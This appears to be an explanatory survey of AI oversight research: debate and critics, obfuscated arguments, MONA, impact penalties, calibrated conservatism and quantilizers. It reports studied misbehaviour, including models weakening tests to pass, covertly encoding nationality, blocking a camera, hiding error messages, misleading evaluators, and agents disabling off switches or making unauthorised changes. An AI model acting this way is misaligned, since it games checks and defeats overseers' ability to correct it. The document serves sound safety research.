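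Christiano was unconvinced, because an overseer can reject unclear cases. If he asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one that measures 6.000001 inches, he can ask for a taller pile. If he can't tell whether a program halts, he can send it back. Wentworth answered that this fails when the proposer is in effect searching for cases that fool the checker, because the next attempt may look fine and be just as bad. He said reviewing papers seems easy only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. If missing one meant a death sentence, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that by that standard, nobody would be competent to write papers either.

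Christiano thought the main difficulty was finding a flaw, since the checker has to look everywhere for it. But a second AI can do the looking, and once it reports a security hole in a program, a person can usually confirm it quickly. He had looked at entries to a contest for writing innocent-looking code that does something malicious, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick soon after someone pointed it out. He asked for a case in which a flaw was hard to confirm even after it had been pointed out. Wentworth thought the lack of such cases meant little, since people would mostly fail to notice them. He cited juries, which he regards as wildly unreliable even when lawyers point out the flaws in each other's arguments. Christiano answered that researchers could look for flaws that take an hour to confirm, then ten hours, then a hundred. In software, they could also settle any dispute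 by carrying out the attack.

That last option is missing for many side effects. Nobody can run the groundwater forward twenty years to settle an argument about a solvent.

Wentworth's other objection, which is closer to the subject of hidden costs, is that the properties that are easy to check usually don't include all the ones that matter. His example is getting a sore neck from sitting at a desk. The chair, desk and screen hold his head at an awkward angle, but he adjusts to it without noticing, the pain comes later, and the cause takes some effort to work out. One commenter replied that it's easy to check whether a chair is comfortable to sit on, which is its main property, and that people benefit every day from pepper grinders and water bottles they couldn't have made. These are all visible benefits, so the reply doesn't answer the objection. Christiano's reply about security holes answers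 it better, because a critic can point out the angle of the screen to a buyer who hasn't noticed it. It then matters whether the buyer can confirm what the critic says before buying.

The two objections are also harder to answer when combined. *A minimal viable product for alignment* raises the possibility that people judge proposals from other people more reliably than proposals from a somewhat superhuman model trying to get the highest score. Leike's examples of easy evaluation mostly involve work done by people.

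### How critics and debaters expose a flaw

*Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023) illustrates the basic procedure with a language model that writes an entire code base. A person who reads the code will miss subtle bugs, so a second model reads it and identifies a specific line and an input that makes that line do something unintended. The person then checks only that line with that input. If developers reward the second model for each flaw the person confirms, it learns to find more of them. If they also lower the first model's reward for those flaws, it learns to avoid them.

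In the battery factory example, a critic might claim that the new solvent will reach the town's wells. The overseer can't judge that directly, so the critic divides it into smaller claims: the solvent dissolves in water, soil bacteria don't break it down, and the factory's waste ponds leak. In a debate, the AI that proposed the battery disputes whichever claim it thinks is weakest, perhaps the one about bacteria. The critic divides that claim again, and the two continue until they reach something the overseer can check, such as a laboratory result. The overseer then has to judge only that small point instead of the whole case. Proponents of debate hope that an honest debater can always lead the argument to a point where the overseer can see that the other side is wrong.

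Leike describes these arrangements as levels. People can judge level-one tasks unaided, level-two tasks with an assistant trained only on level-one tasks, and so on. For example, a critic may need a complicated test program to prove that a bug exists, and the overseer may then need another assistant to check the test. Leike sees an obvious difficulty in knowing which level a task belongs to, and therefore when to trust the assistant.

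To find out whether assistance works, Leike recommends a randomised trial with planted flaws. Researchers take a real answer from a model, make a second version with a subtle error, and show each evaluator only one of the two. Only some evaluators have an AI assistant. Because the researchers know where the errors are, they can count how many each group misses. An audience member worried that evaluators might learn to detect signs of tampering instead of the flaw, and Leike agreed that this could be hard to rule out. A deeper limit for hidden side effects is that researchers can plant only the kinds of flaw they have thought of.

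In OpenAI's experiment with critiques of summaries, people with AI help found 50% more flaws than people without it. Leike calls this effect surprisingly strong, given that the model wasn't superhuman and the task isn't hard for people, though he suggests the evaluators may not have been very careful. The OpenAI team also measured the gap between the flaws the model could recognise and the flaws it mentioned in its critiques. The gap was small, but it didn't shrink as models grew.

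Debate has produced some encouraging results too. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), two models argued for different answers to a question about a story that the judge couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, against 60% without a debate, and weaker AI judges did so 76% of the time, against 48%. The debaters could quote from the story, which gave the judges evidence to check. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025), people with strong prior views judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Those who heard two AI advisers argue were 4–10% more accurate than those who consulted one.

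*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, also from 2025, is more discouraging. Joshua Engels and colleagues had models of different strengths play games between an overseer and a system trying to get past it. They used curves fitted to the results to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the overseer was 400 Elo points weaker. In chess, which uses the same kind of rating, that gap means the stronger player scores about ten times as many points. The estimates were 51.7% for debate, 10.0% for finding a back door in code, and 9.4% for a war game. Since the stronger model in these games is trying to win, the figures probably overstate how often an overseer would miss an honest mistake. They suggest success depends heavily on the kind of task and on keeping the critics close to the proposers in ability.

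### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Debate depends on an honest critic being able to find the error in a flawed case. The obfuscated arguments problem is that the critic may not be able to. Suppose a proposer supports a claim with 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and the critic has time to examine ten. If nothing distinguishes the bad step, the critic has a 1% chance of finding it. The critic may be sure that the conclusion is false and still be unable to show the overseer an error. The critic would also find no error in a sound argument of the same length, so the overseer can't tell from the critic's failure whether the argument is sound.

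*Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* illustrates this with prime numbers. Suppose a debater claims that a huge number is prime. A critic could refute the claim by producing a divisor, but finding one may take far too long. A fast statistical test can show that the number isn't prime without revealing a divisor. Leike replies that the critic can explain the test and the overseer can accept the result as evidence. He concedes that a harder case remains, where a model has a reliable intuition that it can't explain or support.

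Leike's example of that case is a drug designed by an AI that predicts biological processes in great detail but can't explain its predictions. Even with an equally capable assistant, people couldn't tell whether the drug was safe without human trials, and *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* accepts that the trials wouldn't detect side effects that appear very slowly. When code rests on an unexplained intuition, Leike would throw it out. This is Dai's rule again, and it has the same drawback, since the overseer discards good work along with bad. Leike thinks that loss may be bearable in alignment research, where the system isn't competing in a market, but drug companies might find it harder to accept.

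*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras (2025), proposes a partial solution. One AI breaks its claim into smaller ones. A second AI assigns each smaller claim a probability of being true, without having to find the flaw, and the first can then challenge those probabilities. The paper proves that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent if the argument is stable, meaning that tiny changes in the probabilities don't overturn the conclusion. The proof doesn't cover an argument that fails if any one of its 1,000 steps is slightly doubtful.

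Bowkis and colleagues, who include Irving, still considered the matter open a year later. Dividing a problem helps only if each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, and some of the parts will themselves call for judgement on which experts may disagree. The overseer must also combine the answers. Ten papers that each suggest an AI system is safe may all rest on the same unproven theory of how such systems behave, which would make the combined case weaker than it looks. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods, including debate, have no satisfactory way to combine uncertain answers that depend on each other. An assessment of side effects would often face this problem, because it would draw on many studies that share the same few assumptions.

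### MONA

Another approach tries to stop the AI from learning plans whose workings the overseer doesn't understand, so that there are fewer hidden costs to find. Commenting on Leike's essay, Christiano said that if developers reward an AI for outcomes, it may learn to seize control of the sensors that report them. If they reward it only for actions that look good in advance, it can't use knowledge they lack. He thought the second method was competitive in most areas at the time, but said the performance gap between the two could grow quickly.

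Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned the second method into a training procedure in 2025. They named it MONA, for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action at time *t* gets credit for everything that follows:

r(t) + γr(t+1) + γ²r(t+2) + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ, at most 1, gives less weight to later rewards. In MONA the action gets credit only for

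r(t) + A(t)

where A(t) is the overseer's judgement, made without waiting for the results, of how useful the action will be in the long run. The AI can still carry out long plans, but only by taking steps that the overseer thinks are leading somewhere good.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings. In one, a language model writes tests for software and then writes the software, earning reward when the software passes. Ordinary training taught the model to write undemanding tests, so its reward rose while its code got worse. Under MONA, the test-writing step got no reward when the software later passed, so the model had no reason to make the tests easy. In another setting, a model summarises a loan application without stating the applicant's nationality and then decides on the loan from its own summary. Its training data are biased, so nationality helps predict the rewarded answer.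 Ordinary training produced summaries that covertly conveyed nationality, and MONA didn't.

The remaining setting is a simple grid world in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the task when a box goes in. An agent trained in the ordinary way learned to block the camera with one box and then push in others for extra reward. The MONA agent pushed in a single box. The overseer did not have to detect the trick in any of the three settings. MONA works because an early step that helps only through a later one gets no reward unless the overseer can see why it is useful.

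MONA doesn't protect against a trick that fits into a single step. If one action is a complete factory design, the AI can exploit the overseer's blind spots within it, and Turner's objection to agents that aim at evaluations still applies. MONA also depends on the overseer's forecast, so a harm that nobody foresees, like Freon's, doesn't lower A(t). MONA does remove the pressure to discover, over many steps, routes to reward that the overseer never considered. A drawback is that the AI doesn't learn from good outcomes the overseer failed to predict.

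### When the evaluator sees only part of the outcome

Waiting for the outcome doesn't solve the problem if the evaluator sees only part of it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Leon Lang and colleagues, 2024) models a person who compares examples of an AI's behaviour after seeing only some of what happened, and who fills in the rest from beliefs about what probably occurred. Training then favours the behaviour that looks best to that person on average.

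Write J for the true value of a way of behaving and J_obs for its average value in the eyes of the evaluator. The evaluator sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates. If E⁺ is the average overestimate and E⁻ the average underestimate, then

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

Suppose training finds the behaviour with the highest J_obs, but its true value J is lower than that of the best available behaviour. It looks at least as good as the best behaviour and is actually worse, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. It must therefore make the evaluator overestimate more, underestimate less, or both. Lang and colleagues call greater overestimation deceptive inflation, though it requires no intention to deceive. In one of their examples, an AI installs software and hides the error messages, so a failed installation looks like a clean one. They call reduced underestimation overjustification, where the AI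 wastes effort on showing that it did well, for instance by filling the screen with detailed logs that the user didn't want.

In the terms used earlier, J_obs is visible merit and E⁺ − E⁻ is hidden harm, which is negative when the evaluator is too pessimistic. The theorem therefore gives the direction of the error, but not its size, for any optimum that isn't truly the best. It also assumes that training finds the optimum exactly.

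Lang and colleagues also asked whether designers could make better use of the same feedback. If the designers know what the evaluator could see and what the evaluator believed about the rest, they can sometimes recover the evaluator's true preferences, except for a constant that doesn't affect any choice. In other cases, no amount of feedback is enough. If two outcomes always look the same to the evaluator and lead to the same beliefs, the evaluator's comparisons can't reveal that one is much worse.

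Later in 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found a similar effect in practice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, they trained models on human approval and gave evaluators between three and ten minutes to judge each answer. With training, the models became more convincing but not more accurate. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on a reading task and 18.3% on a programming task.

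Lang and Patrick Forré followed up the theory in 2025 with *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. Since nobody can write down exactly what an evaluator believes, they suggest approximating those beliefs from the internal workings of a large AI model. They present the proposal as preliminary, and their analysis again shows that some ambiguity about the evaluator's values can remain.

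## The case for limiting side effects without listing them

AI critics and debaters can warn an overseer about a harm only if one of them thinks of it. According to the third position, an AI can avoid many harms that nobody has thought of. Designers who can't list the side effects can penalise change itself, so that the AI does its task and otherwise leaves the world roughly as it was.

Nobody in 1930 knew how chlorine destroys ozone, but a chemist might have worked out that a gas as unreactive as Freon would stay in the air, and that a large industry releasing it would alter the atmosphere for a long time. Under a rule against widespread, lasting change, this would have counted against Freon even without a theory of how the gas might do harm.

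Current AI agents often cause side effects while completing a task. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading language models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and counted unauthorised actions such as editing the wrong item or contacting the wrong person. In 12.8% of the runs that achieved their goal, the agent also made an unauthorised change, which an overseer checking only the result would have missed. The benchmark's designers could count these changes because they had specified what each task authorised. Impact measures, which penalise an AI for how much it changes the world, are meant for situations where nobody can write such a specification.

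### Holding everything else fixed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, whose main theorem describes how an incomplete proxy can lead to ruin, also prove a more hopeful result about an ideal case. Suppose the robot keeps every attribute that the proxy omits at its starting value. Write s_J for the attributes in the proxy and s_K⁰ for the starting values of the others. The human gives the robot the proxy

Ũ(s_J) = U(s_J, s_K⁰)

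which is the human's own utility function U with the omitted attributes fixed at their starting values. As long as the robot doesn't disturb those attributes, Ũ equals U in every state it reaches, so any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility.

Their content recommendation system shows that this rule prevents a loss but also rules out some gains. Suppose revenue starts at 2, engagement quality at 4, diversity at 4 and well-being at 8, for a total of 18. If the system can sacrifice diversity and well-being to maximise the other two, the total falls to 14.1, as before. If it has to hold them fixed, it can only rebalance revenue and engagement quality, which raises the total to 18.3. The gain is small because the rule forbids the best available trade, which was between revenue and well-being.

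Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the human can do better by changing the proxy at regular intervals. Each time, the human includes the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity (the extra utility per unit of resource), and the robot holds the rest fixed. Under some conditions on the shape of U and the resource limit, this leads to the best possible state. In the example, the first proxy would cover revenue and well-being and raise the total to 19.7, and two more rounds would bring every attribute to 5, for a total of 20. But the human can only choose between attributes they know about, so this doesn't help with a harm nobody has thought of.

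The ideal case also requires a robot that can avoid changing things nobody has mentioned to it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this a difficult problem, since these things are presumably numerous and unknown. Every useful project also changes something (even a clean battery factory takes up land), so practical methods penalize change instead of forbidding it.

### Putting a price on change

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent a total reward of

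r − β·d

where r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the world has moved from a baseline state, and β sets the price. An agent that crosses a room should walk around a vase, because breaking it would save only a moment. An agent that makes an omelette should break the eggs, because the reward is large and there is no other way to earn it. A strict ban on irreversible change would also ban omelettes.

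The simplest choice of d depends on how easily the agent could return to the baseline. This has a serious flaw. Once the agent has broken one vase it can't return, so it already pays the maximum penalty and can break a hundred more at no extra cost. Krakovna and colleagues instead measure how many possible states become harder to reach. If x is the current state and b is the baseline state, their relative reachability penalty is the average over all states y of

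max(R(b; y) − R(x; y), 0)

where R(x; y) is 1 if the agent is already in state y, 0 if it can never get there, and lower the longer the journey takes. In one test, an agent had to push a box out of its way. Under the simpler penalty it pushed the box into a corner, where the box would be stuck for good. Under relative reachability it took a longer route and pushed the box to the side.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, extend the idea from states to goals. Turner is the same researcher who later argued against agents that aim at ratings. In this method, called attainable utility preservation, the designers supply a set of auxiliary goals alongside the main reward R. For each auxiliary goal *i*, Q_i(s, a) is the amount of that goal the AI could achieve if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued the goal as well as possible. Writing ∅ for doing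 nothing, the method defines

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

and gives the AI the adjusted reward

R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

The penalty adds up how much the action changes the AI's ability to pursue each auxiliary goal. Dividing by the scale turns this into a proportion, so the units of the auxiliary goals don't matter. The number λ sets how much the AI gives up to avoid change.

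The auxiliary goals don't have to include what the designers really want. If a factory robot breaks an expensive machine, it interferes with every goal that depends on the machine, probably including the one its designers should have given it. Turner and colleagues assume that the designers will notice their mistake and correct the reward. The penalty is meant to keep that correction from coming too late.

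The formula penalises gains in an AI's ability to pursue goals, as well as losses, to discourage it from evading shutdown. Suppose an AI expects people to switch it off if it does nothing. Hiding would leave it better able to pursue almost any goal than being switched off would, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds, each with a tempting side effect such as wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person or disabling an off switch. Each auxiliary goal assigned a random number between 0 and 1 to every state. An agent with the full method achieved the best available outcome in all five worlds, while an ordinary agent did so in two. They report that as few as five random goals were enough. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) repeats the conclusion that agents can avoid side effects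 without being told what counts as one.

These experiments don't cover effects that the AI fails to predict, because the successful agent had a perfect model of its surroundings and took its estimates of the auxiliary goals from a learning agent that had practised in the same world for 6,000 episodes. An AI that knew only the chemistry of 1930 would have predicted that Freon had no effect on a goal such as limiting ultraviolet light at ground level, though a goal about the composition of the air might have revealed a problem.

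### Two options and a missing goal

A small example shows how much depends on the auxiliary goals. Suppose λ is 30 and there are three auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if the AI does nothing, so the scale is 30. Option A, which is familiar to the overseer, has a benefit of 5 and changes the goals' values to 9, 10 and 11, for a penalty of 2. Option B, which is unfamiliar, has a benefit of 8 and doesn't affect any of the three goals.

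Adding a fourth goal, also worth 10 under the baseline, raises the scale to 40. B cuts this goal's value to 2, and A leaves it unchanged.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Three goals | 5 − 30 × 2/30 = 3 | 8 − 30 × 0/30 = 8 |
| Four goals | 5 − 30 × 2/40 = 3.5 | 8 − 30 × 8/40 = 2 |

B does the same damage in both rows, but with three goals the AI chooses it by a wide margin, because the penalty counts only effects that bear on at least one auxiliary goal. An impact penalty also ignores how new an option is, whereas a rule based on familiarity would have counted against B from the start.

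A higher λ doesn't help if the relevant goal is missing. With three goals and λ at 60, A's score falls to 1 and B's stays at 8. The penalty lowers the scores of other options but not B's, so an AI that searches widely under a strong penalty will tend to find options with side effects that none of the goals measure. Adding goals at random can also make things worse. If the designers add three more goals that neither option affects, for a total of seven, B's damage becomes a smaller share of the scale, and B wins again by about 4.6 to 4.1.

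Turner and colleagues would reply that real goals are connected. Spilled paint gets in the way of every task that needs a clean floor, so even a random set of goals will probably include some that the spill affects. Their success with five random goals supports this for grid worlds, where a crate in a corner blocks much of what an agent could do. It's less clear that a slow rise in ultraviolet light would affect many randomly chosen goals.

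### Adjusting the penalty after a loss

Designers also have to choose λ. If it's too low, the penalty does little, and if it's too high, the AI does nothing. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust it according to results. Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, replaces the auxiliary goals with several overseers, which can be weaker AI models. Each overseer scores every action the AI is considering. If q_i(s, a) is the score from overseer *i* and a₀ is a cautious baseline action, the penalty is

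Δ(s, a) = Σ |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀)|

The AI then takes the action with the highest U(s, a) − λ_t Δ(s, a), where U here is its own estimate of the action's value. Afterwards the system observes a loss ℓ_t between 0 and 1, and updates λ by the rule

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ℓ_t − α)

where α is the rate of loss that the designers will accept and η controls the size of each adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a full loss raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.005, so it takes 19 harmless steps to cancel one loss. If losses come more often than once in 20 steps, λ keeps rising and the AI becomes more cautious.

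Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss up to time *t* is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/(t + 1)

where λ₀ is the starting value and λ̄ is a value high enough that the AI always takes the baseline action. Losses above the target rate push λ up, but it can't rise far beyond λ̄, because there the AI takes the baseline action, which by assumption causes no loss. The total excess loss therefore has a limit, and its effect on the average shrinks over time. This holds even if an adversary picks the situations the AI faces.

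The method was tested on two text adventure games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of games with ethical choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the games. Five overseers running on a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored Sonnet's options for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. Each figure below averages ten runs of 100 steps.

| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
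|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always baseline | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| α = 0.05 | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| α = 0.10 | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| α = 0.15 | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

Violations stayed fairly close to the targets. In the first game, the loosest target did not noticeably reduce the reward, since the difference between 55.5 and 54.0 is well within the variation between runs. In the second game, it reduced the reward by about a fifth. The method also kept violations close to the targets in a coding experiment. In a simulated landscape where danger varied with the seasons, it earned a total reward of 70, compared with 62 for a fixed λ that had almost the same rate of harm.

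The game results don't show what happens when harm is hidden. Separate calls to Sonnet 4.5 counted the violations, and this count determined both the loss and the baseline. The baseline was the action with the fewest violations, so it was safe by construction, and the experiment left out any violation Sonnet overlooked.

The mathematical guarantee has the same limit, because it covers only observed losses. A harm that nobody notices enters the update as ℓ_t = 0, which lowers λ and makes the AI less cautious. Overman and Bayati do allow for delay. If every loss becomes known within D steps, the bound grows by D/(t + 1). The system has to run for about 20 times as long as the delay to bring that extra term below five percentage points. In the worst case, that would be 880 years for Freon, where the first warning came after 44 years, so the guarantee offers little against slow harms.

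The proof also assumes that every action except the baseline changes at least one overseer's score. If an action like B leaves all the scores unchanged, no value of λ can stop the AI from choosing it. Even if people later discover the damage and λ rises, the AI will abandon its other options and keep choosing B. When the overseers react only slightly to a harmful action, a high enough λ stops it but also suppresses many harmless actions. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes, because it controls the average rate of loss over a long run.

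### Choosing a baseline

An impact measure has to compare the world with something. If it uses the starting state, an obvious choice, it also counts changes that have nothing to do with the AI. Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent that compares the world with its starting state has a reason to take the dish off the belt before the customer can eat it. Agents took the dish off the belt under two of the three penalties the researchers tested.

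Comparing the world with how it would be if the agent had never acted solves this problem but creates another. In a second test, a vase was about to fall off the end of a conveyor belt, and the agent earned a reward for rescuing it. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so the intact vase counted as a continuing deviation from the baseline. Many agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

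Both research teams prefer to compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is then penalized only once for rescuing the vase and gains nothing by putting it back. To account for delayed effects, the agent can simulate two futures, one in which it takes the action and then does nothing, and one in which it does nothing from that step on. The agents that Turner and colleagues tested simulated nine steps. Krakovna and colleagues include all later steps but give the distant ones less weight. Either way, a harm that takes decades to appear may hardly affect the penalty.

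Krakovna, whose forum name is Vika, returned to the problem in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), which describes a conflict between penalising delayed effects and avoiding the incentive to undo good work. Suppose an AI opens a valve that will drain a factory's waste pond into a stream unless somebody closes it. The AI is penalised for the future spill when it opens the valve. After that, doing nothing also leads to the spill, so the AI gets no credit for closing the valve. A baseline that gave it a reason to close the valve could also give the AI in the vase test a reason to put the vase back. To treat the two cases differently, someone has to specify that rescuing the vase was the purpose of the task and the spill wasn't.

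Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road. If it stops steering, the car crashes, so spilling coffee in the car makes no difference compared with that baseline. "Keep following the road" would be a better baseline, but then somebody has to define a sensible default for every task. A factory AI that stops acting might leave pumps and valves unattended. The guarantee for Calibrated Collective Oversight assumes that the baseline causes no loss, which would be false in that case.

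### Useful options with large effects

A penalty on all change also discourages improvements. Suppose option C is a new source of cheap power with a benefit of 25, and it raises each of the original three auxiliary goals from 10 to 20. With λ at 30, the penalty is 30 and the score is 25 − 30 = −5, which is worse than doing nothing. An option that reduced all three goals to zero would incur the same penalty.

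The designers could penalise only losses, which would raise C's score to 25. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains hinders desirable change. But in their off-switch test, when the baseline was never acting, agents with a loss-only version of relative reachability or the attainable utility measure disabled the switch, while agents also penalised for gains left it alone. A loss-only penalty therefore allows more useful change, but it can also remove an agent's reason to accept being switched off.

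Designers could also start with a high λ and lower it until the AI does something useful. Turner and colleagues suggest this would reduce the risk of deploying an AI that isn't cautious enough. In the example, C becomes better than doing nothing once λ falls below 25. But an option with the same benefit that wipes out all three goals becomes acceptable at the same point, so no value of λ allows one and rules out the other.

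Telling harmful side effects from harmless ones requires some information about what people want. On the AI risk podcast AXRP (2021), host Daniel Filan asked Krakovna whether a measure of side effects could be independent of human wishes, using the example of someone deliberately steering a hurricane into an important city. Krakovna thought an impact measure probably couldn't be both useful and independent of human values, and credited the point to Rohin Shah. Her paper had already suggested using human feedback to give some states more weight than others. Turner and colleagues suggest training the AI on tasks related to its future work, such as handling vases and cleaning, and then using those tasks as auxiliary goals.

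Researchers who work on these methods disagree about how much they can achieve. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) describes how hard it is in practice to choose the baseline, the measure of change and the strength of the penalty, but still presents the approach as promising. In *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, Turner spent five minutes listing objections to his own line of research, including the possibility that even a complete solution wouldn't help people give an AI the right values.

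That objection matters less to an overseer who only wants to avoid approving a harmful battery factory. The designers still have to list what is worth preserving, but that list can be much shorter than a list of everything that might go wrong. The single goal of keeping the groundwater clean applies to every solvent, including those nobody has invented yet, provided the AI can predict where the solvent will go.

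## The case for holding back unfamiliar actions

An AI that can't predict where a new solvent will go may still be able to tell that nobody has used it before. According to the fourth position, that is reason enough to hold back, even if nobody can say what is wrong with the solvent. Cohen and Hutter (2020) point out in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that a human supervisor may fail to recognise that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, yet the sequence may be so intricate that the supervisor would never carry it out by accident. Staying close to what people normally do can therefore prevent some mistakes that their judgement would miss.

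### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, who also formalised informed oversight, proposed a rule of this kind called a quantilizer. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from MIRI, the research institute where she worked, describes it. The designers supply a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is. The quantilizer ranks these actions by visible merit, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of them at random.

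Write γ(a) for the probability of action *a* under the trusted distribution. The quantilizer keeps only a share q of the total probability and scales it up to fill the whole, so it takes action *a* with probability at most γ(a)/q. If the hidden cost H is never negative, it follows that

expected H under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected H under the trusted distribution

With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected hidden harm is at most 100 times that of the trusted distribution. If a disastrous action has a probability of one in a million under the trusted distribution, the quantilizer takes it with a probability of at most one in ten thousand. The bound depends only on how rare an action is, so it also restricts superhuman ideas. For example, if a brilliant plan has a probability of one in a billion under the trusted distribution, the quantilizer takes it with a probability of at most one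 in ten million.

A quantilizer's random choice is essential. Suppose the trusted distribution has an average hidden harm of 0.001, all from one action with a one-in-a-million probability and a harm of 1,000. If that action also has the highest visible merit, an AI that takes the best-looking action causes a harm of 1,000 every time, whereas a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes at most 0.1 on average. Ryan Carey explains in *When to use quantilization* that subtracting a penalty for rarity doesn't solve the problem, because the AI still settles on one action, which may carry all the hidden harm. Taylor proved that no rule achieves higher expected visible merit than a quantilizer under the same limit on how much likelier any action can become.

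The fraction q is closely related to how hard the AI searches. If an AI draws n candidates from the trusted distribution and proposes the best, no action becomes more than n times as likely as it was under that distribution. Choosing the best of 100 such candidates therefore gives the same bound on hidden harm as a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

Designers still have to choose q. If k is the average hidden cost under the trusted distribution, the quantilizer's true value is at least the average visible merit of the top fraction minus k/q. With normally distributed merits, measured in the same units as before, this gives:

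| q | Average visible merit | Guaranteed value, k = 0.01 | Guaranteed value, k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1.65 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1.67 | −7.33 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | −6.63 | −96.63 |

Visible merit improves slowly as q falls, while the possible hidden cost grows tenfold at each step. An overseer who sees only the second column has no reason to stop lowering q. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this danger as a knob that seems to improve performance while it raises the risk, until the system fails, possibly without warning. The best value of q depends on k, but nobody can measure k directly because it is an average of costs that people miss.

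### Where the trusted distribution falls short

A quantilizer protects against actions that people would hardly ever take, but it can repeat the harmful ones they do take. If workers dump waste in a river on one day in a hundred, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 that draws on their behaviour may do it every day. A quantilizer would probably have allowed Freon too. Midgley and Henne found it by looking at the periodic table, so a distribution modelled on the industrial chemists of 1930 might have given it a fair chance of selection.

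The bound also weakens when an AI makes many choices in a row. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a disaster requires ten particular steps, each with a probability of one in a hundred under the trusted distribution. People would complete the sequence by chance once in 10²⁰ attempts. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that chooses each step separately could take every step with certainty. Choosing among whole ten-step plans restores the limit of a 100-fold increase in probability, but the designers then need a trusted distribution over whole plans.

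Like the earlier proposal to spread an agent's choices over many highly rated plans, choosing at random helps only if most of the top-rated options are good. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses an agent that sees a false reward in some states and picks at random among all states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. Suppose there are 10,000 states with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, and at most one is corrupt. With the threshold at 0.99, about 100 states qualify, so the average true reward is at least 0.98 even if the corrupt state is worthless.

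Carey identifies a further assumption, that hidden effects are only ever harmful. If they can also be hugely beneficial, a quantilizer has no guarantee, and the only safe course is to copy the trusted distribution exactly. For example, experienced factory staff might spend an hour a day on small repairs that don't count towards any target. A quantilizer that ranks their working days by output would favour the days when they skipped the repairs.

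A quantilizer could draw its trusted actions from a language model trained on human writing, but Adam Jermyn doubts in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that quantilizing such a model gains much. Reaching the top 1% takes about 100 samples for each answer, and he suspects that developers would do better to use the computing power for a larger model. A commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that optimise without any human reference, not to make language models safer. LessWrong's *Quantilization* page calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build.

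### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter take a different route, in which an option counts as unfamiliar if the AI's own experience doesn't settle what would follow from it. Their agent keeps a large collection of world models. Each one is a complete hypothesis about what the agent would observe, and how much reward it would receive, after any sequence of actions. The agent updates their probabilities as evidence arrives. To make a choice, it takes the most probable models in order until their combined probability exceeds a number β, then follows the policy π that solves

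max over π of [ min over models ν in the set of V(π, ν) ]

where V(π, ν) is the expected reward from policy π if model ν is true. In other words, the agent assumes the worst that any of the leading models predicts, and does as well as it can under that assumption.

Suppose an agent has three models with probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. A familiar option is worth 0.5 under all three. A new option is worth 0.9 under the first, 0.8 under the second and nothing under the third. With β = 0.95, the agent considers only the first two models, so the new option is worth at least 0.8 and the agent chooses it. With β = 0.98, the agent also considers the third model, and the new option's worst case falls to zero. The agent then chooses the familiar option, even though the new one is worth 0.87 on average and the third model has a probability of only 3%.

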